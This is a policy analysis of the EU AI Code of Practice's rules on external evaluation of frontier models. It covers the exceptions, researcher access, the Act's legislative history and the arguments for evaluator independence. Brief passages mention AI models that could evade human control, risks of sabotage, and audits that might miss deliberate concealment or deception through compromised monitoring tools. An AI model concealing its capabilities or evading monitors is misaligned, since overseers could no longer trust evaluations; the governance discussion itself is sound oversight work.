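The company makes each of these judgements first and does not need the AI Office's approval before release. It must normally submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may come up to 15 business days later. The company must still send an interim version without delay, but this need not include the justification for not using outside evaluators. The model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the Office learns why no outsider tested it.

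The reporting rules also have a gap. A company must always justify its use of the exception for similar models, but it has to justify a failed search for evaluators only if "no independent external evaluator was involved" in the pre-release evaluations. If a company hired a cybersecurity specialist but found nobody to test for biological risk, the rule, read literally, would not require it to explain the missing biology test. That reading would be hard to reconcile with a duty that applies to each risk. The company would still have to describe the relevant safety margin.

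The AI Office can challenge the company's judgement afterwards. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Such requests could cover the benchmark scores behind a claim of similarity, or the dates and replies from a failed search.

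Martino Lena argues that such access is necessary but insufficient, because companies still partly decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, so their results are hard to compare. This matters for the exception for similar models. If one company calls a three-point increase minor and another calls it material, the AI Office cannot easily tell which is being too lenient unless both ran the same test in the same way.

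### Access for researchers after release

Measure 3.5 contains a separate duty that begins when a model is on the market. To help with monitoring, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model. For each systemic risk, this access covers:

- the most capable version on the market;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards;
- the written reasoning of both versions, where available.

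The company can provide access through an online interface, on its own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. It must publish suitable criteria for choosing among applicants, and may set stricter criteria for the version with the fewest safeguards.

Unlike the rule on testing before release, this duty does not excuse a company that searched for suitable evaluators and failed to find them. A company is excused for a given risk only if its model is similarly safe or safer for that risk. But the company decides how many evaluators are adequate, and the Code sets no deadline for answering applications, so a company could follow the wording while admitting only a few researchers and admitting them slowly.

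Researchers who do get in have some protection. The company may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train models on their inputs or outputs without express permission. It may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they do not:

- deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission;
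- deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in violation of EU law;
- deliberately use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure cannot let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The third draft's limit was 30 days, so the final text gives companies roughly two more weeks.

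These researchers can correct a mistake only after the public has the model. Their findings may still force the company to reassess the model, and may show that it was never a suitable reference for later models.

### Four invented cases

#### A slightly improved successor

The company from the earlier example has a model that is slightly better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments. The predecessor came out in May 2025, so it can be the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. The company knows its own model well, and nobody has reported any serious misuse.

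The old model scores 41% on a 200-question benchmark, and the new one scores 43%. The architecture, tools and safeguards are the same. The company can argue that a two-point gain is minor and does not materially increase the biological risk.

That may be true, but the benchmark is too small to establish it. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to +12 points for the difference. Because this doesn't rule out a 12-point improvement, a careful company would run more questions before claiming the exception, rather than conclude that the scores are equal within the margin of error. The required safety margin supports this approach.

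The Code specifies what the company must compare, but what counts as "minor" or "material" is a matter of judgement. The company could probably release this model without outside testing for biological risk if a larger test confirmed that the gain was small. It would still have to make the comparison for the other risks. For instance, if it had also enabled the new model to operate a computer, it might need outside evaluators to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

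#### A large jump in cyber capability

Suppose a company's best existing model completes 20% of the tasks in a demanding test of hacking skills, and its new model completes 70%. That increase is not "minor" on any reasonable reading, so the company cannot use the similar-model exception for cyber risk. It must bring in outside evaluators before release unless its search for them fails.

A rival's equally capable closed model cannot serve as the reference either. The company also has to reconsider the other risks. A model that can break into computer systems may be better at evading human control, so the company may need an outside evaluation of that risk too, though the model's ability to manipulate people may not have changed.

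If the outside evaluators conclude that the model is too dangerous to release, the company may still release it, provided it can justify calling the risk acceptable. It must give the AI Office that justification and explain what part the evaluators' findings played in its decision.

#### An evaluator that refuses the contract

A third company opens a public call four months before launch. Only one qualified laboratory replies, and it rejects the draft contract. Whether the company can use the exception for a failed search depends on what the laboratory objected to.

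Under the Code, evaluators who need commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. A laboratory that needs such information but refuses to agree is not adequately qualified, and the company then has a strong case for the exception. Refusal does not disqualify a laboratory that can do the work without the information. If the laboratory and the company disagree about what the work requires, the company decides first.

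The company's case is much weaker if the laboratory objected to a clause that lets the company edit the laboratory's conclusions. An independent external evaluator must reach its conclusions free from the company's control, so a laboratory that accepted this clause would no longer meet the definition. The company would have caused the failure by offering terms that no independent evaluator could accept.

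A disagreement over price is harder to resolve. Read literally, the rule does not require the company to accept a high price, and the company has failed to appoint anyone. But given the rule's purpose, the company should at least have to show that its offer was realistic for the work involved. The AI Office could ask for the draft contract and the correspondence, but it may not see them until after the launch.

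#### A small European firm

A firm with 60 employees could train a model that passes the compute threshold but is well behind the frontier. The model could then be classified as having systemic risk unless the firm persuades the Commission otherwise. The independent experts who led the drafting warned in their statement on the chapter that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

The firm's best option is probably the exception for similar models. Because the firm has no earlier model of its own, it looks for an open one that scores at least as high on every relevant benchmark. An open model from before July 2025 may qualify if the firm can learn enough about its training and safeguards. A newer one qualifies only if it has completed the Code's assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report, and an unrelated firm may not be able to confirm either. If the comparison succeeds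 for every identified risk, the firm needs no outside evaluators before release and does not have to offer researchers free access afterwards.

If the first exception fails for even one risk, a small firm must search for evaluators on the same terms as a much larger company. It can publish a call cheaply but may not be able to afford an evaluator that responds. The Code does not specify whether a lack of money counts as a failure to appoint. The firm may ask the AI Office for help. It does not have to, but its claim that it had no alternative would be less convincing if it had never asked.

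## Whether the AI Act allows a duty of outside evaluation

The AI Act neither explicitly requires outsiders to test a model nor forbids a code of practice from asking for this. Industry associations argued that the drafters of the Code had revived a duty that lawmakers had rejected. The record of the 2023 negotiations partly supports this argument, since lawmakers discussed compulsory outside testing and omitted it from the Act. But they kept independent testing as an option and left much of the detail on risk assessment to a code.

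### The industry argument

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies, objected on the day the second draft came out. CCIA Europe's press release *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) listed mandatory third-party assessment among the measures that EU lawmakers had "already explicitly rejected". It warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process.

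Other associations made similar points about the third draft. Euronews (2025) quoted Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe, who complained that mandatory third-party assessment remained in the text "although not an obligation in the AI Act itself". The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, made the legal argument in more detail in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It wrote that recital 114 offers outside testing only as an option, and that any addition to the balance struck in the Act must go through a legislative procedure.

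Put together, these objections form an argument with four premises:

1. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify who must do it.
2. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", so the provider may choose.
3. Lawmakers considered mandatory outside assessment and rejected it.
4. A code may not add a duty that the law left out.

CCIA relied mainly on the third premise, and eco on the second and fourth.

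### What Article 55 and recital 114 require

The AI Act does not itself require outside evaluation. Article 55(1)(a) makes the provider responsible for evaluating its model, which it can do through its own staff or a contractor. Hacker (2023), summarising the political deal reached on the Act that December, listed model evaluation and adversarial testing among the new duties but did not mention outside testers. When the first draft of the Code appeared a year later, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for such external audits.

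The European Commission's *Recital 114* comes closest to addressing a duty of outside evaluation. It calls for model evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, including adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

A recital explains the purpose of a law and helps courts interpret it, but it cannot create duties or rights by itself. Recital 114 therefore cannot oblige a company to hire outside evaluators or give it a right to test only in-house.

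The word "or" supports eco's reading, because a company can do all its own testing and still act as the recital describes. But eco gives little weight to the words "as appropriate", which are also in the recital. With those words, lawmakers set a standard that depends on the model and its risks rather than letting the provider choose freely, and a regulator can check whether a company has applied that standard sensibly.

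In-house testing may be appropriate for a small update to a well-understood model. It is much harder to defend for the first model that might guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, because an error in the company's only study could lead it to release a dangerous model.

Recital 114 supports outside testing for some models, but the Code makes it the default for every systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The exception for similar models brings the Code closer to the recital by excluding many of the models for which outside testing would add least. The Code has the least support from the recital when a small firm with an unremarkable model has no suitable reference model and must still look for evaluators.

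### What lawmakers considered in 2023

The third premise is about the Act's negotiating history. The European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission negotiated the final Act in closed meetings called trilogues. Documents from that period show several proposals for independent testing of "foundation models", the term then used for what the Act calls general-purpose models.

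#### Parliament's position

Parliament's negotiating position, adopted on 14 June 2023, included a proposed Article 28b that would have required providers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks and to test their models during development. Two law firms described the role of outside experts differently. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* refers to comprehensive testing "with the involvement of independent experts", which sounds compulsory. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* says providers "may seek to rely on" such experts.

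Even on Fieldfisher's stronger reading, Parliament asked for less than the Code does, because a company can involve an independent expert in a study that its own staff design, run and score. Parliament's position shows that lawmakers saw value in outside expertise, but it is weak evidence that they wanted a strict duty of independent evaluation.

#### The Spanish presidency's plan

The clearest proposal for compulsory testing came from Spain, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council. The presidency described it in a note to member states' representatives dated 17 October 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All providers of foundation models would document their internal red-teaming. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to:

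- arrange regular external red-teaming before release, by testers whom the new AI Office had vetted;
- submit the results to the Office;
- undergo regular compliance checks after release, which the Office would organise and independent auditors or researchers would carry out.

The Office would keep a register of vetted testers that providers could consult. The scheme was modelled on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The presidency also proposed external red-teaming for widely used AI systems, and suggested a threshold of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

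The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommended in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) that developers give vetted researchers access for external inspections such as red-teaming.

Some companies were also open to compulsory outside testing, but only for providers that kept their models closed. On 24 October, the European AI Forum, a non-profit network, issued a joint statement with the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) criticised the presidency's red-teaming process as not clear enough and warned about costs. But the compromise it proposed kept external red-teaming by vetted testers for closed models, followed by independent audits. Companies that published their models and the required documentation would have been exempt.

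#### How the duty disappeared

The negotiators discussed foundation models on 24 October but reached no agreement, according to a later Council of the European Union note under the same title. In early November the presidency circulated a new proposal. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), it provided for adversarial evaluations of "high-impact" models by "internal or qualified external red teams". The law firm describes this as a requirement on the Commission, so it may not have been a duty on companies. Either way, the proposal now allowed internal testers as well as external ones.

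France, Germany and Italy then opposed the presidency's whole approach. They wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, rather than prescriptive obligations, as Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Negotiators were still deadlocked after a technical meeting on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

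The next compromise from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, dated 28 November, dropped the external red-teaming duty. It proposed that all providers of general-purpose models evaluate them, and that providers of models with systemic risk also assess and reduce those risks. Adversarial testing appeared only in an annex on technical documentation, where providers would describe any "(internal and/or external)" testing they had arranged. Annex XI of the final Act has nearly the same wording.

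Article 55(1)(a) of the final Act restored a duty to conduct adversarial testing, but not the requirement that outsiders do it. This is the best evidence for CCIA's position, because lawmakers had a proposal for compulsory external testing and adopted a law that mentions external testing only as one possibility.

The same November text allowed the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, as the final Act does. Industry can therefore also argue that lawmakers, who evidently knew how to write independent experts into the law, would have required companies to use them if they had wanted to. But the experts in this provision help the regulator investigate a company, so it is little evidence of how a company should assess its own model before release.

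#### Whether this amounts to a rejection

The word "explicitly" in CCIA's statement is stronger than these documents support. They show a proposal, a deadlock over a much larger package, and a new text without the proposal. They record no vote on external testing and no statement by the negotiators that they had decided against it. Someone may have said so in a closed meeting, but CCIA cited no document in its press release.

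In the 28 November note, the presidency wrote that its proposal contained "only very limited obligations" and introduced codes of practice, through which companies would meet their systemic-risk duties. Lawmakers could therefore have removed the testing duty because they opposed it, or because they expected a code to cover it. Member states may well have had different reasons. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the final deal as a combination of substance from Parliament's position, the Council's structure and elements of other EU digital laws. It is risky to infer a single intention from such a text.

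The presidency's plan was also stricter than the Code. It would have bound every provider of a very capable model, and the AI Office would have vetted the testers. The Code's rule applies only to providers that have agreed to it by signing, and they choose their own evaluators and may rely on either of two exceptions. Lawmakers could have opposed the presidency's plan without objecting to the Code's rule.

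The third premise is therefore partly right. Lawmakers considered a general legal duty of outside testing and did not adopt it, but the available record does not show that they also decided to keep such testing out of a voluntary code.

### Whether the Code may add what the Act leaves open

A code limited to what the Act already specifies would have no purpose. The Code sets a minimum period for evaluations and qualifications for the people who run them, neither of which is in the Act. Article 56 expressly provides for codes to include measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, in proportion to those risks. The law firm Slaughter and May lists Articles 55(1) and 56(2) among the provisions on which the Code's safety section is based.

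A code may explain how to carry out a legal duty, but eco is right that its drafters cannot use it to amend the law. The fourth premise is thus sound as a general principle, though it defeats the rule on external evaluators only if that rule creates a new duty rather than describing a way to perform an existing one.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an anonymous industry paper on the second draft, argued that mandatory third-party assessment contradicts the Act's risk-based approach, under which stricter duties apply where risks are greater. The rule is proportionate to risk insofar as it covers only the class of models that the Act regulates most strictly and largely spares models no more dangerous than earlier ones. But within the remaining group, the Code treats a modest risk and an extreme one alike, so the objection has some force. The paper recommended "independent testing"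 instead, without explaining how that would differ. The drafters moved in this direction in the final text by replacing outside risk assessment with outside model evaluation.

#### The AI Office's reading of Article 55(1)(b)

The debate in 2024 and 2025 focused on testing, and therefore on point (a) of Article 55(1). In October 2026, the AI Office linked external evaluators to point (b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. On its page about evaluator requirements, the European Commission called external evaluators' involvement "a key element" of that work, citing Article 55(1)(b) and the Code.

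Point (b) gives the rule a better legal footing. Under point (a), a company can argue that it has run a state-of-the-art evaluation and doesn't have to do more, but point (b) requires it to have assessed the risk adequately. If a company's own study leaves serious doubt about whether its model helps novices make a weapon, and an independent study could resolve that doubt, the company may not have adequately assessed the risk if it refuses to commission one. Recital 114's choice between internal and external testing also matters less here, because it concerns how companies evaluate models, and point (b) covers all risk assessment and mitigation.

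Still, neither point (a) nor point (b) mentions external evaluators. Point (b) is also broad enough that a regulator could use it to justify almost any sensible precaution, so it needs to be read together with the requirement of proportionality. The AI Office's interpretation is not final, because the Office described its report on evaluators as its current views, which may change, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

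#### How voluntary the Code is

The Code does not impose a duty on anyone who has not signed it, which is the simplest reply to the fourth premise. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli stressed that companies can demonstrate compliance by other means. The article also helps in checking the industry's claim of overreach, because Caroli accused the drafters of going beyond the Act in another measure of the second draft but described the revised rule on external assessors as a concession to industry. She also reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favoured mandatory assessment.

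Critics can answer that a voluntary code may become the practical standard. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. The Commission also expects non-signatories to compare their measures with the Code, so the rule on external evaluators becomes the starting point even for a company that never accepted it. During the drafting, companies also knew that the Commission could impose binding common rules if the Code was late or inadequate.

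*How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, makes almost the opposite complaint. It argues that a code stricter than the Act would put signatories at a disadvantage compared with non-signatories. That can be true only if non-signatories can comply with the Act by doing less. In that case, the Code is voluntary in practice as well as in law, and a company that dislikes the rule can decline to sign. If non-signatories have to do just as much, signatories have no such disadvantage, but the objection that the Code has become compulsory is much stronger.

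CCIA kept its general objection when the final text appeared. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called the burden on providers "disproportionate", although Andrews reported that its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, acknowledged that the safety measures had been streamlined.

### Where the argument succeeds

The first premise is correct. The second is partly correct, because recital 114 permits in-house testing but does not make it sufficient for every model. The third correctly describes what the Act omits but overstates what lawmakers decided. The fourth does not preclude a rule that companies accept voluntarily and that gives them a proportionate way to meet their existing duties.

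The AI Office cannot treat outside evaluation as a universal legal requirement. If the Commission wanted to fine a non-signatory that had tested a new model entirely in-house, it would have to show that the company had breached Article 55, for example because its evaluation was unreliable or its risk assessment had a serious gap. Showing that the company had ignored Appendix 3.5 of the Code would not be enough. The Code is one route to compliance among several, so if the Office rejected every assessment that lacked an outside evaluator, whatever the quality of the evidence, it would be enforcing a duty that lawmakers left out of the Act.

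## Why researchers want evaluators who are independent

Because the AI Act does not specify who must test a model, the case for the Code's rule depends on what independent evaluators add. Researchers and civil society groups have made four main claims:

- a provider that wants to release a model has a reason to test it lightly or to read the results kindly;
- outsiders find problems that insiders miss;
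- regulators and the public can trust independent results that they could not check themselves;
- a duty to use outside evaluators protects those evaluators, who otherwise depend on a provider's invitation.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models, which is much more than the Code requires. The paper's 48 authors have a stake in the question as well as expertise. Some work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models for AI companies or want to do more of this work. Three others, Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, helped lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter.

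### What the groups asked the drafters for

Soder and Oueslati (2025) made the most specific demand in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They wanted third-party assessment by default, with a single exemption for providers that could not find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. Soder worked at the think tank interface and Oueslati at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The final Code has a similar exemption for a failed search and suggests a public call that also lasts four weeks. But the drafters kept the exception for similar models, which Soder and Oueslati wanted to remove.

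WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, went further and called for "robust third-party assessments by default for all GPAI models", which would have included models below the systemic-risk threshold, to which the Act's evaluation duty does not apply. WITNESS also described exemptions for in-house expertise and for similar models as unprecedented in the regulation of other industries. The drafters had already dropped the exemption for in-house expertise when they replaced the second draft.

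Other groups asked for less. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the phrase "are encouraged" appeared 30 times in the second draft. It recommended firm requirements and "independent evaluation protocols", and asked again for commitments in response to the third draft. ALLAI worried that the first draft's vague references to "best-in-class" evaluations would let providers settle for minimal testing, but it did not ask for outside testers. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft had weakened the safeguards overall, but welcomed the changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from independent assessment.

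### Whether release pressure distorts testing

A provider that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, because it benefits if the test finds no serious risk. It can make that result more likely without falsifying anything, by running a small study. In the earlier example of an uplift study with 50 novices in each group, if the model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the study has less than a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 200 people in each group and might delay the launch, so a provider in a hurry may settle for the smaller study.

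Soder and Oueslati argue that this problem is especially serious for general-purpose models because testers have so much discretion over their methods. They compare internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams. Brundage and colleagues add that a company may press its safety team to narrow the scope of its work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also warn of groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

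There is some evidence of such pressure at AI companies. According to Campos, Anthropic changed one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4, so that the standard no longer covered theft by insiders. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk. Campos suspected that it had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time. Campos is inferring a motive, and the example concerns security rather than a test result, but the timing is consistent with such pressure.

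Soder and Oueslati also point to Enron, Wirecard and Boeing. Boeing is the closest parallel to AI developers evaluating their own models. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft as a warning against letting manufacturers certify their own work under commercial pressure. Enron and Wirecard, however, both had outside auditors, so their scandals are evidence against relying on auditors who are external but not independent. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting, so the firm was checking work it had helped to design and had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

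None of these examples shows how often release pressure changes an AI company's findings. Providers have reasons to test honestly, since a serious incident could harm them far more than a delay. Campos thinks companies tend to put other work ahead of safety, not that they are hostile to it. That tendency is enough to justify independent evaluation, because an underfunded test can miss a danger as easily as a dishonest one.

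EU law already requires outside checks in other fields. Soder and Oueslati cite syringes, boilers and the largest online platforms, the last of which must undergo external scrutiny every year under the Digital Services Act. A boiler inspector can apply a settled standard, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An outside evaluator therefore has nearly as much discretion as the provider's own staff, so it matters a great deal whether the evaluator, like the provider's staff, has a conflict of interest.

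### Whether outsiders find what insiders miss

The most direct evidence that outside testing can change a product comes from government testers. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. A typical private evaluator might not do as well, because the two institutes have had deeper access than most outsiders get. The developers might also have found the same problems themselves with another month of internal testing.

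Outsiders can also improve a developer's evaluation methods. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked third parties to criticise its risk assessment. They saw earlier drafts, including work on how far somebody could increase the model's dangerous capabilities by training it further, and sent recommendations.

Outside testing has a longer record in computer security, where companies routinely pay outside specialists to attack their systems, a practice called penetration testing. Brundage and colleagues note that these specialists can find critical weaknesses that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed. An evaluator that works with several AI companies can also recognise a problem it has seen elsewhere.

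Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* gives a simpler reason for outside evaluation: one team rarely has all the expertise it needs. A company may employ excellent machine-learning engineers but nobody who has worked in a high-security virology laboratory.

#### The advantages of insiders

One objection to independent evaluation is that a company's staff know the model better. They trained it, they can ask colleagues about odd results, and they can work on the evaluation for months. Brundage and colleagues largely concede this, writing that outside assessments involve only a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. Outsiders rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, and some lose part of that time to software faults, tight limits on use, or a model that changes during the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models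 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that little time and limited access can make outside evaluations less rigorous.

That would be a strong argument against replacing internal tests with external ones, but the Code requires both. A weaker second test can still be valuable if it misses different things. Suppose a company's staff miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time, and outsiders, who have less time, miss it 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it only 12% of the time. But if the outsiders reuse the company's prompts and assumptions, and so overlook everything the staff overlooked, both miss it 30% of the time.

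Evaluators therefore need the freedom to design their own tests. The chapter that the European Commission published does not explicitly guarantee this. Under it, companies give evaluators the results of past evaluations and the sets of test questions, where appropriate. This saves time, but an evaluator with three weeks may be tempted to rerun the company's tests with small changes. The requirement for some open-ended testing, meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, encourages evaluators to go beyond those tests.

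#### Who chooses the risks

Outside assessors can also miss a risk because nobody asks them to look for it. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission whose signatories included The Future Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Pour Demain, raised this problem among other complaints. The third draft of the Code had made it optional for companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and risks from child sexual abuse material. The letter argued that outside assessment would lose some of its value because assessors would examine only the risks the company had identified.

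The final Code has the same structure. Every signatory must assess the four specified risks, so a company cannot keep outsiders from evaluating biological weapons or cyberattack risks by leaving them off its list. The duty to bring in an outside evaluator covers any other risk only once the company has identified it. An independent evaluator is therefore better placed to correct how a company measures a known risk than to correct its list of risks.

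### Whether others can trust the result

Even when a company tests its own model honestly, the results have limited value to people who cannot check them. Campos gave the example of Gemini 2.5, which Google released well before publishing the document that described its safety tests. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had released the model before finishing the tests or had only been slow to report them.

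Publishing everything would not be a good solution, because some details would help people who want to build weapons or get around a model's safeguards, and others are trade secrets. An independent expert can examine such material privately and report their conclusions publicly. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR also saw the full version of a relevant safety document, so it could state publicly whether Anthropic had been reasonable in what it removed from the published version, which readers of that version could not have judged themselves.

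Soder and Oueslati think small European companies would benefit most. A start-up that builds a product on a large provider's model usually has to accept the provider's terms and cannot insist on seeing evidence. If the provider had to commission an independent test, they argue, the start-up would get credible information about the model without paying for it.

The final Code helps the regulator more than it helps the start-up, because evaluators' reports go to the AI Office and nobody has to publish them. The company must also describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators, or arrange for them to send this information to the Office themselves. The second option is useful because an evaluator is more likely than the company to report problems with access, such as spending half of a three-week evaluation waiting for a working account.

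#### When a favourable report misleads

An outside test can also make a model look safer than the evidence justifies, because the company could describe the model as "independently tested" even if the test was shallow. How much a favourable report should reassure people depends on how likely a dangerous model was to fail the test. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and a shallow test clears 95% of safe models but also 80% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 17%. If it instead passed a test that cleared the same share of safe models but only 20% of dangerous ones, the chance would fall to 5%.

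Financial auditors know this problem as the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. To avoid repeating it, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of an AI company state its level of assurance, on a scale of four:

| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What the audit could still miss |
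|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks of work that relies heavily on the company's own statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2** | Months of work based mainly on direct evidence | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, and long-running concealment |
| **AAL-3** | Continuous monitoring over several years, with full access | Highly sophisticated deception, for example through compromised monitoring tools |
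| **AAL-4** | Continuous checks by several teams, including checks of the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the third very difficult today at best, and the fourth infeasible. Most of the outside evaluations the Code requires will probably resemble the technical part of the first level. These evaluations are still useful, as long as nobody treats the results as proof of safety.

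The Code has no such scale, but it does address one source of false confidence. A company can submit an evaluator's report without endorsing it. More importantly, an evaluator who reports on one risk is not endorsing the company's decision to release the model. Evaluators who fear being misquoted would benefit from stating this in their reports.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Independence has at least four parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others.

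Financial independence is the easiest kind to measure. In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit because auditors have so few frontier companies to work for. They also want fees that do not depend on the result, a strict separation between testing and consulting, and lead auditors who own no shares in the company they audit. The Code forbids financial dependence but sets no percentage.

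**Management** concerns who directs the work. A company's internal audit team may be separate from the people who build the model, but both have the same employer. Staff who move between companies and evaluators create a subtler problem. Other professions use a "cooling-off" period before somebody may audit a former employer, but so few people understand frontier models that a long ban could exclude many of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could instead do a narrow technical task under somebody else's direction. Management also includes control over the data. The Code bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without express permission, which makes it harder for them to learn the test and train the next model to pass it.

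**Control over publication** determines whether anyone else hears about a bad result. Under the Code, evaluators keep control over publishing their findings when a company includes their reports in its Model Report. But confidentiality obligations still apply, so a broadly written contract could remove much of that control. A company can reasonably be allowed to correct factual errors in a draft. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the points at which the company may comment and recording its objections, so that this doesn't become a right to edit the conclusions.

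**Freedom from retaliation** protects evaluators who report bad results. The Code explicitly bans retaliation only against evaluators who test models after release, although a bad result is most inconvenient for the developer before release. Partnership on AI has asked for "robust safe harbor provisions" for evaluators in future versions of the Code, and for more detailed guidance on testing before and after release. Even a wider ban might not protect an evaluator from losing future work, since a developer that declines to renew a contract is not suing the evaluator or blocking its account.

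#### A paid evaluator that is external only

An invented example shows how these parts interact. A testing firm earns $2 million a year, half of it from one AI company that pays $500,000 for each of two studies. That fee is realistic, since Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. The firm has its own managers and owns no shares in the AI company. The contract gives the firm three weeks, limits the study to three laboratory tasks and lets the AI company comment on the draft. The fee is the same whatever the result.

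Suppose an evaluation firm writes in a draft report that a model gives novices substantial help with one of the test tasks. The company that developed the model replies, correctly, that the sample was small. In the final report, the firm writes that it found "no consistent evidence of uplift across tasks". This is true, and nobody has made a threat. But the firm gets half its income from this company and hopes to test its next model in six months, so a reader cannot tell whether the firm changed the sentence because of the sample size or because of the next contract.

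An evaluation firm that depends financially on the company whose models it tests should fail the Code's definition of independence. If a charitable foundation paid for its work instead, the firm would no longer need the company's money, but it would still need the company's permission to test the next model before release. If this counts as "operational" dependence, which the Code also rules out, almost any evaluator that specialises in unreleased models would be disqualified. If it does not count, an evaluator can meet the definition and still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company.

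### Whether a duty protects evaluators

Campos said that evaluators have traditionally had "extremely little bargaining power". A company could stop working with one that was too negative, so evaluators avoided asking for too much. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure and note that it can lead evaluators to soften critical conclusions. Both accounts come from people in or close to the field and are credible about how evaluators feel, but neither identifies a particular finding that an evaluator softened.

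The Code improves the position of evaluators as a group. Without it, a company that disliked outside criticism could skip outside testing altogether. A signatory now usually has to appoint an outside evaluator and explain its choice. The AI Office can ask why a company replaced a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one.

An individual evaluator gains less, because the company can still hire a competitor. If only two laboratories can test for a certain risk, each can insist on decent terms, but if twenty can, the company can look for the one that asks for the least time and writes the most lenient reports. A larger market would therefore make the duty easier to meet but could weaken each evaluator's position, unless they all work under similar terms. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts.

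Campos expected the Code to help evaluators speak more openly but not to solve the problem entirely. A fuller solution would probably require someone other than the company to choose the evaluator, or at least to pay it. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding for audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But little evidence exists on how well any of these arrangements works, and the paper recommends research rather than a particular arrangement. The Code lets the company choose its evaluator and does not specify who should pay.

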